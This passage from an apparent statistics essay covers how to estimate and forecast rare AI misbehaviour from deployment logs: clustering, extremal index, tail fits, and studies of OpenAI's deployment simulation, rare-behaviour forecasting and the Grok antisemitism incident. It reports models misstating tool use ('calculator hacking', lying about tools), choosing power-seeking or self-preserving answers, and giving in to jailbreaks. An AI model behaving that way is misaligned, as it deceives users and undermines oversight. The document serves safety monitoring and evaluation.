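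Ordinary error bars treat every graded response as independent, which makes them too narrow by a factor of √D_f. For D = 5.6, the correct error bar is 82% wider than the ordinary one at f = 0.5 but only 2% wider at f = 0.01, where the ordinary one is good enough.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the most detailed public example of sampling from real traffic. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user turns uniformly from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders checked only that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, fabricated facts and lying about tools. After the new model's release, the same graders checked a sample of its real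 traffic. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused failures before, cover only disallowed content, such as harassment. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real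 rate was 35.2.

The main hypothesis of Williams and colleagues' study failed. On their preregistered test, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates no better overall than assuming they would equal GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66), although it did better in 11 of 20 categories. Many of the rates had barely changed between the two models, which makes that assumption hard to beat.

The charts of these rates show Bernoulli standard errors, which treat each graded response as an independent draw. This is reasonable as far as clustering within conversations is concerned, because the GPT-5.4 sample contained about as many conversations as graded turns, so few conversations, if any, could have contributed two flags. The much larger problem is that the error bars cover only sampling error. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecast errors to differences between the simulated and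 real environments, and no correction for clustering would have reduced those errors.

The design also can't show whether the new model's failures come in episodes, because the new model writes only a single response. The earlier model wrote the previous replies in the conversation, so the new model never continues from its own mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimated rates. This result is only weak evidence about clustering, since many isolated failures and a few long episodes can produce the same rate.

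### How rare a failure the study could detect

Williams and colleagues also asked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misbehaviour, and found none. To say how common an undetected kind could be, they assumed that their audit would catch anything appearing at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. The detectable rate is then the smallest rate q for which

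P(fewer than 10 sightings in 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.005

If sightings are independent, their number is approximately Poisson. A Poisson count with mean 20 falls below ten with probability 0.005, so q = 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

Suppose instead that the failures come in episodes, each leaving exactly five flags in the sample. Ten sightings then require only two episodes, but the number of episodes varies more, relative to its mean, than the number of independent sightings would. With μ expected episodes, the probability of fewer than two is e^(−μ)(1 + μ), which equals 0.005 at μ = 7.43. That is 37 expected sightings, or 5.3 per 100,000.

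| Flags each episode leaves in the sample | Episodes needed for ten sightings | Expected episodes required | Detectable rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Above ten flags per episode, the detectable rate rises in proportion to the number of flags.

OpenAI has not published the share of traffic that it sampled, but it can be roughly estimated from the 18 billion weekly ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025. If the turns eligible for the study made up only 1% of that volume, a two-week window would contain 360 million of them, and 700,000 would be a sample of about 0.2%. At that rate, an episode would need about 2,600 flagged outputs to leave five in the sample. That is far more than an ordinary conversation contains, so the original threshold of 2.86 is sensible for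 failures that cluster within conversations.

However, a jailbreak prompt that spreads among users or a faulty update could produce thousands of flagged outputs. For failures like these, the length of the window matters more than the size of the sample. If a certain kind of prompt goes viral once a month on average, there is a 63% chance that none will in a given two weeks, and grading ten times as many responses from those two weeks would not change that.

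The threshold also depends on whether the audit can recognise a new problem after ten sightings, and there is little evidence that it can. Williams and colleagues applied the audit retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, but they point out that this was a single and relatively common behaviour.

### Grading in two stages

To see episodes, a developer could sample whole conversations instead of single responses. Hall and Scotto's results for values that go missing in long stretches show how well this can work. In the model above, with θ = 0.3, grading 1% of the sequence in unbroken runs averaging 100 responses gives an index of 0.31, compared with 0.98 for scattered responses. But nearly all the sampled conversations would contain no failures. If each episode falls in its own conversation, sampling conversations also multiplies the sampling variance of this log's flag count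 by D, compared with grading the same number of single responses.

It is more efficient to grade a small random sample first and then read the whole conversation around each flag. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) introduced a similar design, which ecologists use to count rare animals that live in groups. They search randomly chosen squares of land, and whenever they find an animal they also search the neighbouring squares, continuing outwards until they find no more.

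Suppose a log of ten million responses has the same mix of episodes as the invented log, with 2,000 flagged outputs in 600 episodes, and each episode has its own conversation of 50 responses. Grading 1% of the log, or 100,000 responses, yields about 20 flags. On average, eight of these come from episodes of eight failures, six from episodes of six, three from episodes of three, and three are isolated failures. Reading the 20 conversations in full adds at most 980 responses, about 1% more work, and reveals the size s of the episode behind each flag.

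Large episodes are more likely to leave a flag in the sample, in proportion to their size, so the analyst needs to average over flags in the right way:

D ≈ average of s = 5.6

θ ≈ average of 1/s = 0.30

The average of 1/s works because the s members of an episode of size s each contribute 1/s, and so add up to one. Dividing the sum of 1/s by f therefore estimates the number of episodes in the whole log, here 6/0.01 = 600. With 20 flags, the standard errors are about 0.6 for D and 0.07 for θ. In the thin sample alone, both quantities would be close to 1, so an analyst could learn much less from it.

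The main danger is pooling the results of both stages. The 20 conversations contain up to 112 flagged outputs (fewer if two flags lead to the same conversation). Dividing 112 by the 100,980 graded responses gives a rate of 111 per 100,000, when the true rate is 20. Meeden and Qureshi (2024), in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, give the same warning about the usual estimator in ecological surveys. The developer should report the flag rate from the initial random sample, which is unbiased, as Thompson notes. Thompson's improved estimator replaces each initial observation with the average over its group. This can help with severity scores, but for yes/no flags every member of the group has the value 1, so the estimate stays the same.

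The follow-up needs to cover responses both before and after the flag. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) studies a related technique for internet traffic called sample-and-hold, which starts counting a flow's packets only after sampling one of them and so misses the earlier ones. In a stored log, the earlier responses are still available. The developer can also search the same user's other conversations and copies of the same prompt, repeating the process for each new flag. This would find some of the episodes that span multiple conversations, but it requires identifiers that privacy rules may not allow. OpenAI, for example, removed account-linked identifiers before its analysis.

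Two-stage grading still depends on the first stage finding something. A 1% sample of the original 100,000-response log has an 82% chance of containing no flags, and Meeden and Qureshi consider sensible estimates impossible with two or fewer hits without other information. One remedy is to use a lower severity threshold to decide which conversations to read. The chance of finding a conversation then depends on how many of its responses exceed the lower threshold, so that number must replace s in the weights.

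## Estimating the worst case from clustered scores

An episode count shows how often failures start, but not how severe the worst one will be. Forecasting that severity requires the scores themselves, and usually extrapolating beyond the highest score in the log. Clustering reduces the effective number of draws that produce the worst response, and θ can correct for this. Clustering also reduces the evidence behind the forecast, and no formula can make up for the missing evidence.

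### The generalized Pareto distribution

The standard method, peaks over threshold, uses the excess of each flagged output, meaning the amount by which its score exceeds u. For many kinds of data, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same units as the score and sets the size of a typical excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large excesses become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential distribution. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ caps the score at u − σ/ξ.

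The shape ξ is hard to estimate even from long records. Fawcett and Walshaw (2006), in *Markov chain models for extreme wind speeds*, fitted the distribution to ten years of hourly gusts at High Bradfield in the Pennines, about 86,000 observations. For January, with a threshold of 59.8 knots, they estimated σ at 8.1 and ξ at −0.084. With those values, no January gust can exceed about 156 knots. But ξ had a standard deviation of 0.057, so the data are also compatible with ξ = 0, which would mean there is no upper limit.

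### Return levels

A return level is the score that an episode exceeds once in every m responses on average. Episodes that exceed a score z start at a rate of θ · P(X > z) per response. Setting this rate equal to 1/m and solving for z gives

z = u + (σ/ξ)[(mθp)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ log(mθp) when ξ = 0, where p is the flag rate. Fawcett and Walshaw (2015), in *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes*, use a slightly more exact version that gives practically the same answer for large m. The product mθp is simply the expected number of episodes in m responses.

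A million responses like those in the invented log would contain about 200 flagged outputs in 60 episodes. The table shows the return level for m = 1,000,000.

| Shape ξ | Return level with θ = 0.3 | Return level with θ = 1 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 2.8σ | u + 3.3σ | u + 5σ |
| 0 | u + 4.1σ | u + 5.3σ | no limit |
| 0.2 | u + 6.3σ | u + 9.4σ | no limit |

Ignoring clustering makes the worst case look worse than it is. But in this range the estimate depends more on the tail's shape parameter than on the extremal index θ, and a log with six episodes provides almost no information about the shape.

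The extremal index, θ, does not affect the distribution of excesses over the threshold. *Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension* (2024) points out that shuffling a series at random would leave the same values above the threshold. θ is needed only to get from the distribution of a single response's score to that of the highest score among many responses.

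### Episode maxima or every exceedance

The usual way to fit σ and ξ assumes the excesses are independent, but those within an episode are not. Statisticians disagree about how to handle this. According to *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023), the most common approach is to decluster the data and fit the distribution only to the highest value in each cluster. These maxima are nearly independent, so ordinary standard errors apply.

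An analyst who does this must also replace the flag rate with the episode rate, which is 6 per 100,000 in the invented log, and set θ to 1. Using the episode rate with θ = 0.3 would correct for clustering twice. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, which keeps only cluster maxima, re-estimates the exceedance rate after declustering for this reason.

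Theory supports fitting the maxima. Let θ(x) be the extremal index at threshold x. Dividing the rate of episodes that exceed x by the rate of those that exceed u gives

P(maximum > x | maximum > u) = [θ(x)/θ(u)] · P(X > x | X > u)

If θ is the same at both levels, the cluster maxima have the same distribution as all the exceedances. Eastoe and Tawn (2012) call the use of maxima "strongly justified by underlying asymptotic theory" in *Modelling the distribution of the cluster maxima of exceedances of subasymptotic thresholds*.

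At practical thresholds, however, θ often rises with the level. In the invented log, the higher threshold from an earlier section kept ten of the 20 flagged outputs, in five of the six episodes, and raised θ from 0.30 to 0.50. Half of the flagged outputs exceed that threshold, but five-sixths of the episode maxima do, a fraction equal to (0.50/0.30) · 0.5. If ξ is 0 and the new threshold is d above the old one, the scale estimated from the flagged outputs is d/log 2 = 1.4d. The scale estimated from the maxima is d/log 1.2 = 5.5d, nearly four times as large.

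This difference can also make the forecast too low. Since θ cannot exceed 1, the factor θ(x)/θ(u) eventually stops growing, and from then on the maxima become rarer at the same rate as the individual scores. The tail of the maxima therefore starts shallow and steepens. A generalized Pareto distribution can fit that shape only with a large σ and a ξ that is too low, and the low ξ makes long-range forecasts too low.

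Fawcett and Walshaw found bias in this direction in *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes* (2007). In their simulations, fitting the distribution to cluster maxima seriously biased both the parameters and the return levels, for every declustering scheme and tail shape they considered. Fitting it to all the exceedances made the bias negligible. The ordinary standard errors were then too small, but an existing method of inflating them represented the true uncertainty well. On sea-surge data from southwest England, fitting the maxima gave lower long-period return levels than fitting all the exceedances, as one would expect if the maxima led to underestimates.

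Keeping only each cluster's maximum also discards data. Simulations in *Estimating return levels from serially dependent extremes* (Fawcett and Walshaw, 2012) showed that using every exceedance can make return level estimates more accurate and more precise, if the analyst estimates θ appropriately. With the intervals estimator of θ, precision more than doubled.

The choice of run length can also matter a great deal. In 2015, Fawcett and Walshaw analysed three years of sea surges at Newlyn in Cornwall, which contained 39 cluster maxima. Raising the run length from 10 to 26 observations changed the upper confidence limit for the 1,000-year surge about as much as doubling the block length did in a separate analysis, where the change was almost 17 metres. The usual diagnostic plots did not reveal this sensitivity, because they showed a good fit across a range of run lengths.

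Most of this evidence comes from one pair of researchers, but others have also found problems with using cluster maxima. Eastoe and Tawn proposed a distribution for the maxima that multiplies a term for individual exceedances by a term for dependence within clusters. They report that, on simulated and river data, it estimated quantiles more accurately than the standard fit. Their method still uses the maxima but doesn't assume that the limiting theory already holds at the chosen threshold.

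Using every exceedance is not always more precise. Suppose that ξ is 0, that the limiting theory holds, and that any two excesses in the same episode have correlation ρ. For the invented log, the relative standard error of σ is then

√(20 + 92ρ)/20

where 92 is the sum of s(s − 1) over the episode sizes s. This ranges from 22% when ρ is 0 to 53% when ρ is 1. The six maxima give 1/√6, or 41%, so they are more precise if ρ exceeds about 0.5. Responses in one conversation could well be that similar in severity.

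Fitting all the exceedances is still the better default for a model's log, because a precise estimate is of little use if it is badly biased. Resampling whole conversations gives suitable standard errors and is consistent with the block bootstrap that *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* recommends. A second fit to the maxima is a useful check. With only six episodes, neither fit is adequate, because a 41% error in σ would move the million-response return level by about 1.7σ.

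### Graders with a few fixed levels

The generalized Pareto distribution describes continuous scores, but many graders give discrete ones. On a seven-point scale with a threshold of 5, the only possible excesses are 1 and 2. Software would still return a σ and a ξ, but the resulting forecast might be a meaningless score such as 7.8. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, for example, uses a judge with five levels, of which only the top two count as harmful.

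With such a grader, it is better to estimate how often episodes reach the top score. If two of the six episodes in the invented log contained a score of 7, the rate would be 2 per 100,000 responses. The chance of at least one such episode in the next 10,000 responses would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. This calculation cannot distinguish a bad failure from a catastrophic one if the grader gives both a 7.

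### A line through the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets a continuous score by scoring queries instead of responses. The score is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour. A query that has never caused a failure can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and a slightly different query may have a higher one.

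They convert each probability q to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log q). Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5 become −2.22, −1.53 and 0.37. They then assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the top of the range. This is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0. The score that one query in n exceeds is therefore

ψ(n) = c + s · log n

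Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, the behaviour was a specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate without repeated sampling. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time and off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the line gave them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

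The method also worked on a less adversarial task. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely a model was, under each prompt, to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution.

Jones and colleagues assume independence at the start, when they treat deployment as n queries drawn from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Their test data satisfied this assumption because the model wrote every query for a substance independently from the same instructions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about traffic in which one user sends 30 versions of a request. Jones and colleagues do warn that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

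### Putting θ into the forecast

If risky queries cluster, the highest of n scores behaves like the highest of nθ independent scores, where θ is the extremal index. With θ = 0.3, the forecast for a billion queries is the same as for 300 million independent ones. This moves the forecast down the line by log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 in log n.

Suppose that the one-in-1,000 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and that s = 0.1. Since −log q shrinks in proportion to n^(−s), the forecast for a billion queries is

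−log q = 13.8 · (10⁶)^(−0.1) = 3.47

which gives q = 3.1%. For 300 million queries, −log q is 3.91 and q is 2.0%. That is a small correction for an extrapolation across six orders of magnitude. It may be smaller still if θ rises towards 1 at the very high scores that the forecast concerns.

The θ in this calculation describes how the queries' scores cluster, and the θ for flagged outputs may be quite different. If someone sends the same query eight times and each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the log will rarely contain two flagged outputs from that run. An estimate of θ from the flagged outputs would therefore be near 1, even though the high elicitation scores come in groups of eight.

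Nor does θ belong in every formula for deployment risk. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour, which is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Repeating a query creates more chances of failure, although it does not change the highest elicitation probability. If each attempt has probability q = 0.1 of producing a harmful response, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one. Replacing n with nθ here would wrongly discard most of those attempts.

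### The worst of n queries

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a more direct route. It estimates the harm probability of each query in an evaluation set, using the reweighting method described earlier. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability at or below τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The derivation multiplies the n probabilities together on the explicit assumption that the queries are independent. For clustered queries, the formula becomes 1 − F(τ)^(nθ). If one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries does is 63% under independence but 26% with θ = 0.3. For 10,000 queries, the chance is nearly 100% under independence and 95% with θ = 0.3. So θ matters most when the expected number of dangerous queries is around one.

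The test of this formula used 309 harmful requests from a public benchmark, each reworded 25 times by another model. A random 30% of the 7,725 queries served as the evaluation set and the rest as the deployment set. The predictions matched the deployment set well. Each request had only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of having no version in the evaluation set, so almost certainly every request appeared there in some form. The result therefore supports predictions only about new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

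Different wordings of a request carry some separate information. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated harm probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Even so, a fairer test would keep all 25 versions of a request on the same side of the split. Random splitting also removes any clustering in time, so the test could not have shown whether the formula needs θ.

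### Ten scores from three prompt families

The forecast's greatest weakness is how little independent evidence supports the line. In real traffic, the ten highest scores might all come from two or three prompt families, such as variations on one jailbreak template, so the line would be fitted to only two or three independent points. This is hard to see on a plot, because scores sorted by size always rise and often look roughly straight.

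For ten independent scores with an exponential tail, even the most efficient estimate of s has a relative standard error of 1/√9, or 33%. For three scores, the error is 1/√2, or 71%. The table applies these errors to the 3.1% forecast for a billion queries, holding the one-in-1,000 score fixed.

| Independent scores behind the line | Forecast with s one standard error lower | Forecast with s one standard error higher |
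|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

Compared with this, the change from 3.1% to 2.0% from including θ is minor. An analyst who includes θ but fits the line as if all ten scores were independent leaves the larger problem uncorrected.

A family that is missing from the evaluation set is worse, because no standard error will reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this case as one source of error in Jones and colleagues' method. If a family makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that M evaluation queries miss it and N deployment queries include it is

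(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, there is an 82% chance that the optimized attacks appear in deployment but not in evaluation. In that case, the line fitted to the evaluation scores describes only the ordinary attacks, and the forecast may be far too low.

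The formula assumes independent queries, and clustering makes a miss much more likely. An evaluation set of 1,000 independent queries has a 4% chance of missing a family with a share of 0.32%. If the queries come in groups of ten from the same family, there are only 100 independent draws, and the chance rises to 73%. Clustering slightly lowers the true worst case through θ, but it also makes a forecast more likely to miss the worst case altogether.

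Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 distinct, real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They evaluated 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual highest probability, the actual value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with a median factor of 28 across the models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

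They drew these prompts at random too, and assumed that evaluation and deployment prompts were independent draws from one distribution, so clustering in time does not explain why the forecasts failed. Possible causes include missing families and a tail heavier than the straight line allows. The evaluation sets were also very small. In a separate test with 5,000 evaluation prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, including a similar one for offensive words. Three of those four scores appeared to approach a ceiling, which the straight line did not account for.

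A generalized Pareto fit with a free shape could follow a curved tail better than a straight line could. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it would still contain no information about a family absent from the evaluation set. Using more than ten scores would not help either. They instead fine-tune the model until the simple forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 while hardly changing the model. They tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt covered in training.

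A developer who cannot retrain the model should first label the family of each of the ten highest scores. Resampling whole families and refitting the line each time gives a more realistic range than resampling single queries. If only two or three families appear, the developer should look for new kinds of prompt before collecting more versions of the old ones. Leaving out one family at a time and forecasting its highest score from the others would show how far off the line's forecasts are for an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

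Simulation can replace some of the extrapolation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a fixed artificial distribution and move in stages towards those that produce more extreme responses. They multiply the probabilities of the stages to get the probability of the most extreme behaviour, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their measures, such as response length, are much finer than a seven-point scale. But they caution against reading the probabilities as rates in deployment, because the artificial prompts do not represent real traffic.

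## When the extremal index misleads: changing rates, differing users and shared causes

The extremal index θ requires that the log be stationary and that extremes far apart in it be nearly independent. Real deployments often break both conditions because developers change the model and its instructions, some users stay riskier than others, one fault can reach all users at once, and attackers copy each other's successes. Software will still return an estimate of θ in these cases, and it may look reasonable.

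### A fault that may or may not be there

Suppose that a new model has a hidden fault with probability 0.1. If the fault is present, it causes ten failures a month at random times. Otherwise there are no failures at all. The expected number is one failure a month, and the chance that a period of t months has none is

0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−10t)

If the log had an extremal index θ, this chance would be e^(−θt), so we can calculate θ for a given period as −log(chance)/t. The last column of the table shows what happens if the fault instead appears or disappears afresh each month.

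| Period | Chance of no failure, lasting fault | Implied θ, lasting fault | Implied θ, fault redrawn monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of a month | 0.990 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A tenth of a month | 0.937 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One month | 0.900 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ten months | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With the redrawn fault, θ settles at about 0.11, because months are independent of each other and a bad month acts as one large episode. With the lasting fault, θ never settles on a single value, because blocks of the log are not even approximately independent. A block of a tenth of a month is clean with probability 0.937, so ten independent blocks would all be clean with probability 0.937^10, or 0.52, but the actual chance of a clean month is 0.90.

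A longer log doesn't help much either. Across models with and without the fault, the number of failures in t months has mean t and variance t + 9t², so the dispersion ratio D is 1 + 9t. The effective number of failures, t/(1 + 9t), is always below 1/9.

One model's log can't reveal any of this. If the fault is present, the log shows about ten failures a month at random times, and every estimator will correctly find no clustering. If the fault is absent, there are no failures to analyze. A month without failures is excellent evidence that this model lacks the fault, since a model with the fault would have such a month with probability e^(−10), but it provides almost no evidence about whether the next model will have it.

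### One update or thousands of posts?

In July 2025 a shared cause of this kind affected Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 brought back a set of old instructions. Grok then began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot to fix it.

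xAI traced the behaviour to particular lines by experimenting with the instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already present in the same thread. So there were two layers of clustering: posts shared a thread, and threads shared an update.

Engadget gives no count of the offending posts. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 3,000 in 1,000 threads. All 3,000 count when measuring the harm, and the 1,000 threads are a reasonable sample for studying which kinds of conversation led Grok to write such posts under those instructions. But for forecasting how often xAI will release an update like this, the whole incident is one episode. Treating the threads as independent would give that rate a relative standard error of about 3%, whereas the exact 95% Poisson interval for one event runs from 0.03 to 5.6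 events per period of the same length.

Declustering by gaps would not have found that answer. A short run length applied within each thread gives roughly 1,000 episodes, and a long one applied to all traffic might give one episode, but only because the failures were dense enough to merge into a single cluster. xAI identified the cause by experimenting with the instructions.

Some of the posts might have appeared even without the update. If the flag rate rises tenfold during an incident, about 90% of the flagged outputs are attributable to it. Replaying the same prompts without the update would help show which ones.

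### Rates that drift between releases

Failure rates change even without a dramatic incident. In OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within each deployment of a model with how much they changed from one model to the next. They found that the variation within a deployment was often larger. This held for the median category, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

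The researchers point out that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment confound the comparison. This is a serious problem for measuring how much the model itself matters, but much less of one here, because a log whose rate changes is not stationary, whatever the cause.

Sampling noise is a better reason for caution. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from just over seven weeks, or some 27,000 a week if they were evenly spread. At GPT-5.2's overall rates, a week would have about 24 flags for disallowed sexual content and between one and two for self-harm. If the rate were constant, with a mean of 24 flags a week, the highest of seven weekly counts would typically be about 1.8 times the lowest. Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent drift, especially in the rare categories.

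Some changes between models are too large for that explanation. The rate of "lying about tools" (misstating or inventing a tool's output) was 65 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 207 for GPT-5.4.

### How a changing rate imitates clustering

Suppose failures are independent, so the correct θ is 1, but their rate jumps from 0.0002 to 0.002 halfway through a long log. Most flagged outputs then come from the second half and have short gaps between them, while the first half contributes a few very long gaps. Clustering also produces many short gaps and a few long ones.

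The intervals estimator divides twice the squared mean gap by the mean squared gap. If a share w of the log has flag rate p, that period contributes gaps in proportion to wp, with mean 1/p and mean square 2/p². Let m be the average of the rates over the log and h the average of their reciprocals. The mean gap is then 1/m and the mean squared gap is 2h/m, so the estimate tends to

θ = 1/(mh)

This is the harmonic mean of the rates divided by their ordinary mean. It equals 1 only if the rate never changes. Other estimators give different results for the same log.

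| Estimator | Estimate when the true θ is 1 |
|---|---|
| Runs, r = 5 | 0.99 |
| Runs, r = 40 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic blocks, two flagged outputs per block on average | 0.51 |
| Intervals | 0.33 |

The runs estimator does well because few gaps are five or shorter, even in the bad half. A large difference between the runs and intervals estimates is therefore a useful sign that the rate is changing. Smaller changes in the rate distort the intervals estimate less. In a log with equal parts GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 traffic, independent failures at the two "lying about tools" rates would give an intervals estimate of 0.73.

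A runs estimate near 1 doesn't make the ordinary error bars safe, though. They describe only the uncertainty in this log's average failure rate, and the next log may have a different rate.

### Letting θ vary

Clustering can also change over time, for example if an update makes a model recover sooner from a bad reply. Auld and Papastathopoulos studied sequences in which the flag rate stays constant but the dependence changes. They give each position i its own θ_i, the chance that a flagged output there is the last of its episode. Under their conditions, the θ_i affect the distribution of the highest score only through their average. If θ were 0.5 on weekdays and 0.2 at weekends, the chance of a clean log would be the same as with a constant θ of 2.9/7 ≈ 0.41.

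Their result requires scores to have the same distribution at every position, and they note that Hüsler discussed in 1986 how hard it is to define an extremal index without this condition. In practice, an analyst can weight by the flag rate. For example, if weekends also had twice as many flagged outputs per response, the expected number of episodes per flagged output would be (5 · 0.5 + 4 · 0.2)/9 = 0.37.

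To estimate a changing θ, the thesis *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events* lets the K-gaps likelihood depend on covariates, meaning other measured variables, or vary smoothly with time. A simple version for a model's log would be

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = α + βx

where x is 1 for responses after an update and 0 before it. Each shortened gap contributes to the likelihood as before, but with its own θ. The flag rate has to be allowed to change as well, or a change in the rate may show up as a change in θ. This takes a lot of data. With 100 gaps on each side of the update and θ near 0.3, only a difference of about 0.13 or more would stand out from sampling error.

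Oceanographers model the changing rate directly. D'Arcy, Tawn and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation*, let both the rate and the typical size of extreme surges vary with the day of the year, and use θ(u, r) to account for the dependence between neighbouring surges. Their data also show why average scores are a poor check on stationarity. At Heysham in north-west England, each month had about a twelfth of the high tides above the median, but those above the 99.9th percentile fell only in February, March and August to October. A chatbot's typical severity score could be just as steady while its worst failures came in particular weeks.

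Another approach is to let the threshold vary with whatever drives the extremes. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) adapts Ferro and Segers's estimator to such a threshold and applies it to daily rainfall. A varying threshold is acceptable for studying clustering in a model's log, but the count in a safety report should use a fixed one.

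Keeping the threshold and rescaling the gaps is simpler. Multiplying each gap by the flag rate at that point in the log gives its length in expected flagged outputs. In the tenfold example, gaps in both halves then have a mean of 1, and the intervals estimate returns to 1. The rates must come from long stretches of log, such as whole releases, because a rate that followed every burst would remove the clustering along with the drift.

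### Users who stay different

As an earlier section showed, when one user in 1,000 is much riskier than the rest, a flagged output raises the chance of another for the same user at any distance. Run lengths, however, are designed for dependence that fades with distance. Buriticá and colleagues state this requirement as an "anti-clustering condition", under which the chance of another extreme more than k steps after the first, within the same block, must approach zero as k grows.

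If a user has 100 responses, each with an independent 10% chance of being harmful, about ten will be flagged. Declustering this sequence gives roughly six episodes with a run length of r = 5, two with r = 20 and one with r = 50. The count doesn't plateau before it reaches one, because the episodes have no natural end. For a user with 1,000 responses and a 1% risk per response, r = 50 still gives about six episodes, and the count reaches one only when r is several hundred.

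It makes more sense to model the differences. A standard choice gives each user a failure rate drawn from a gamma distribution, which takes only positive values and can be very uneven. Let μ be the average number of flagged outputs per user in some period and k the shape of the distribution, with a small k meaning that a few users have most of the risk. Then

D = 1 + μ/k

implied θ = (k/μ) · log(1 + μ/k)

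With μ = 0.02 a month and k = 0.01, D is 3 for a month and 25 for a year, and the implied θ falls from 0.55 to 0.13. This is the same problem as the hidden fault, except that each user has a separate one.

Whether these differences widen the error bars depends on which users the forecast covers. If the same people will be using the model next month, their risks carry over, and using D overstates the uncertainty in the total. The full D applies when the users are a new sample, as they would be after a launch in a new country.

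An easy check for lasting differences between users is whether those flagged in one month are flagged again in the next. In the earlier example, with 100 responses per user per month, about 1.1% of all users would have a flagged output in a given month, compared with 10% of those flagged the month before.

### Attackers repeat what works

Weather doesn't respond to last week's storm. Attackers do respond to last week's jailbreak, and they share it.

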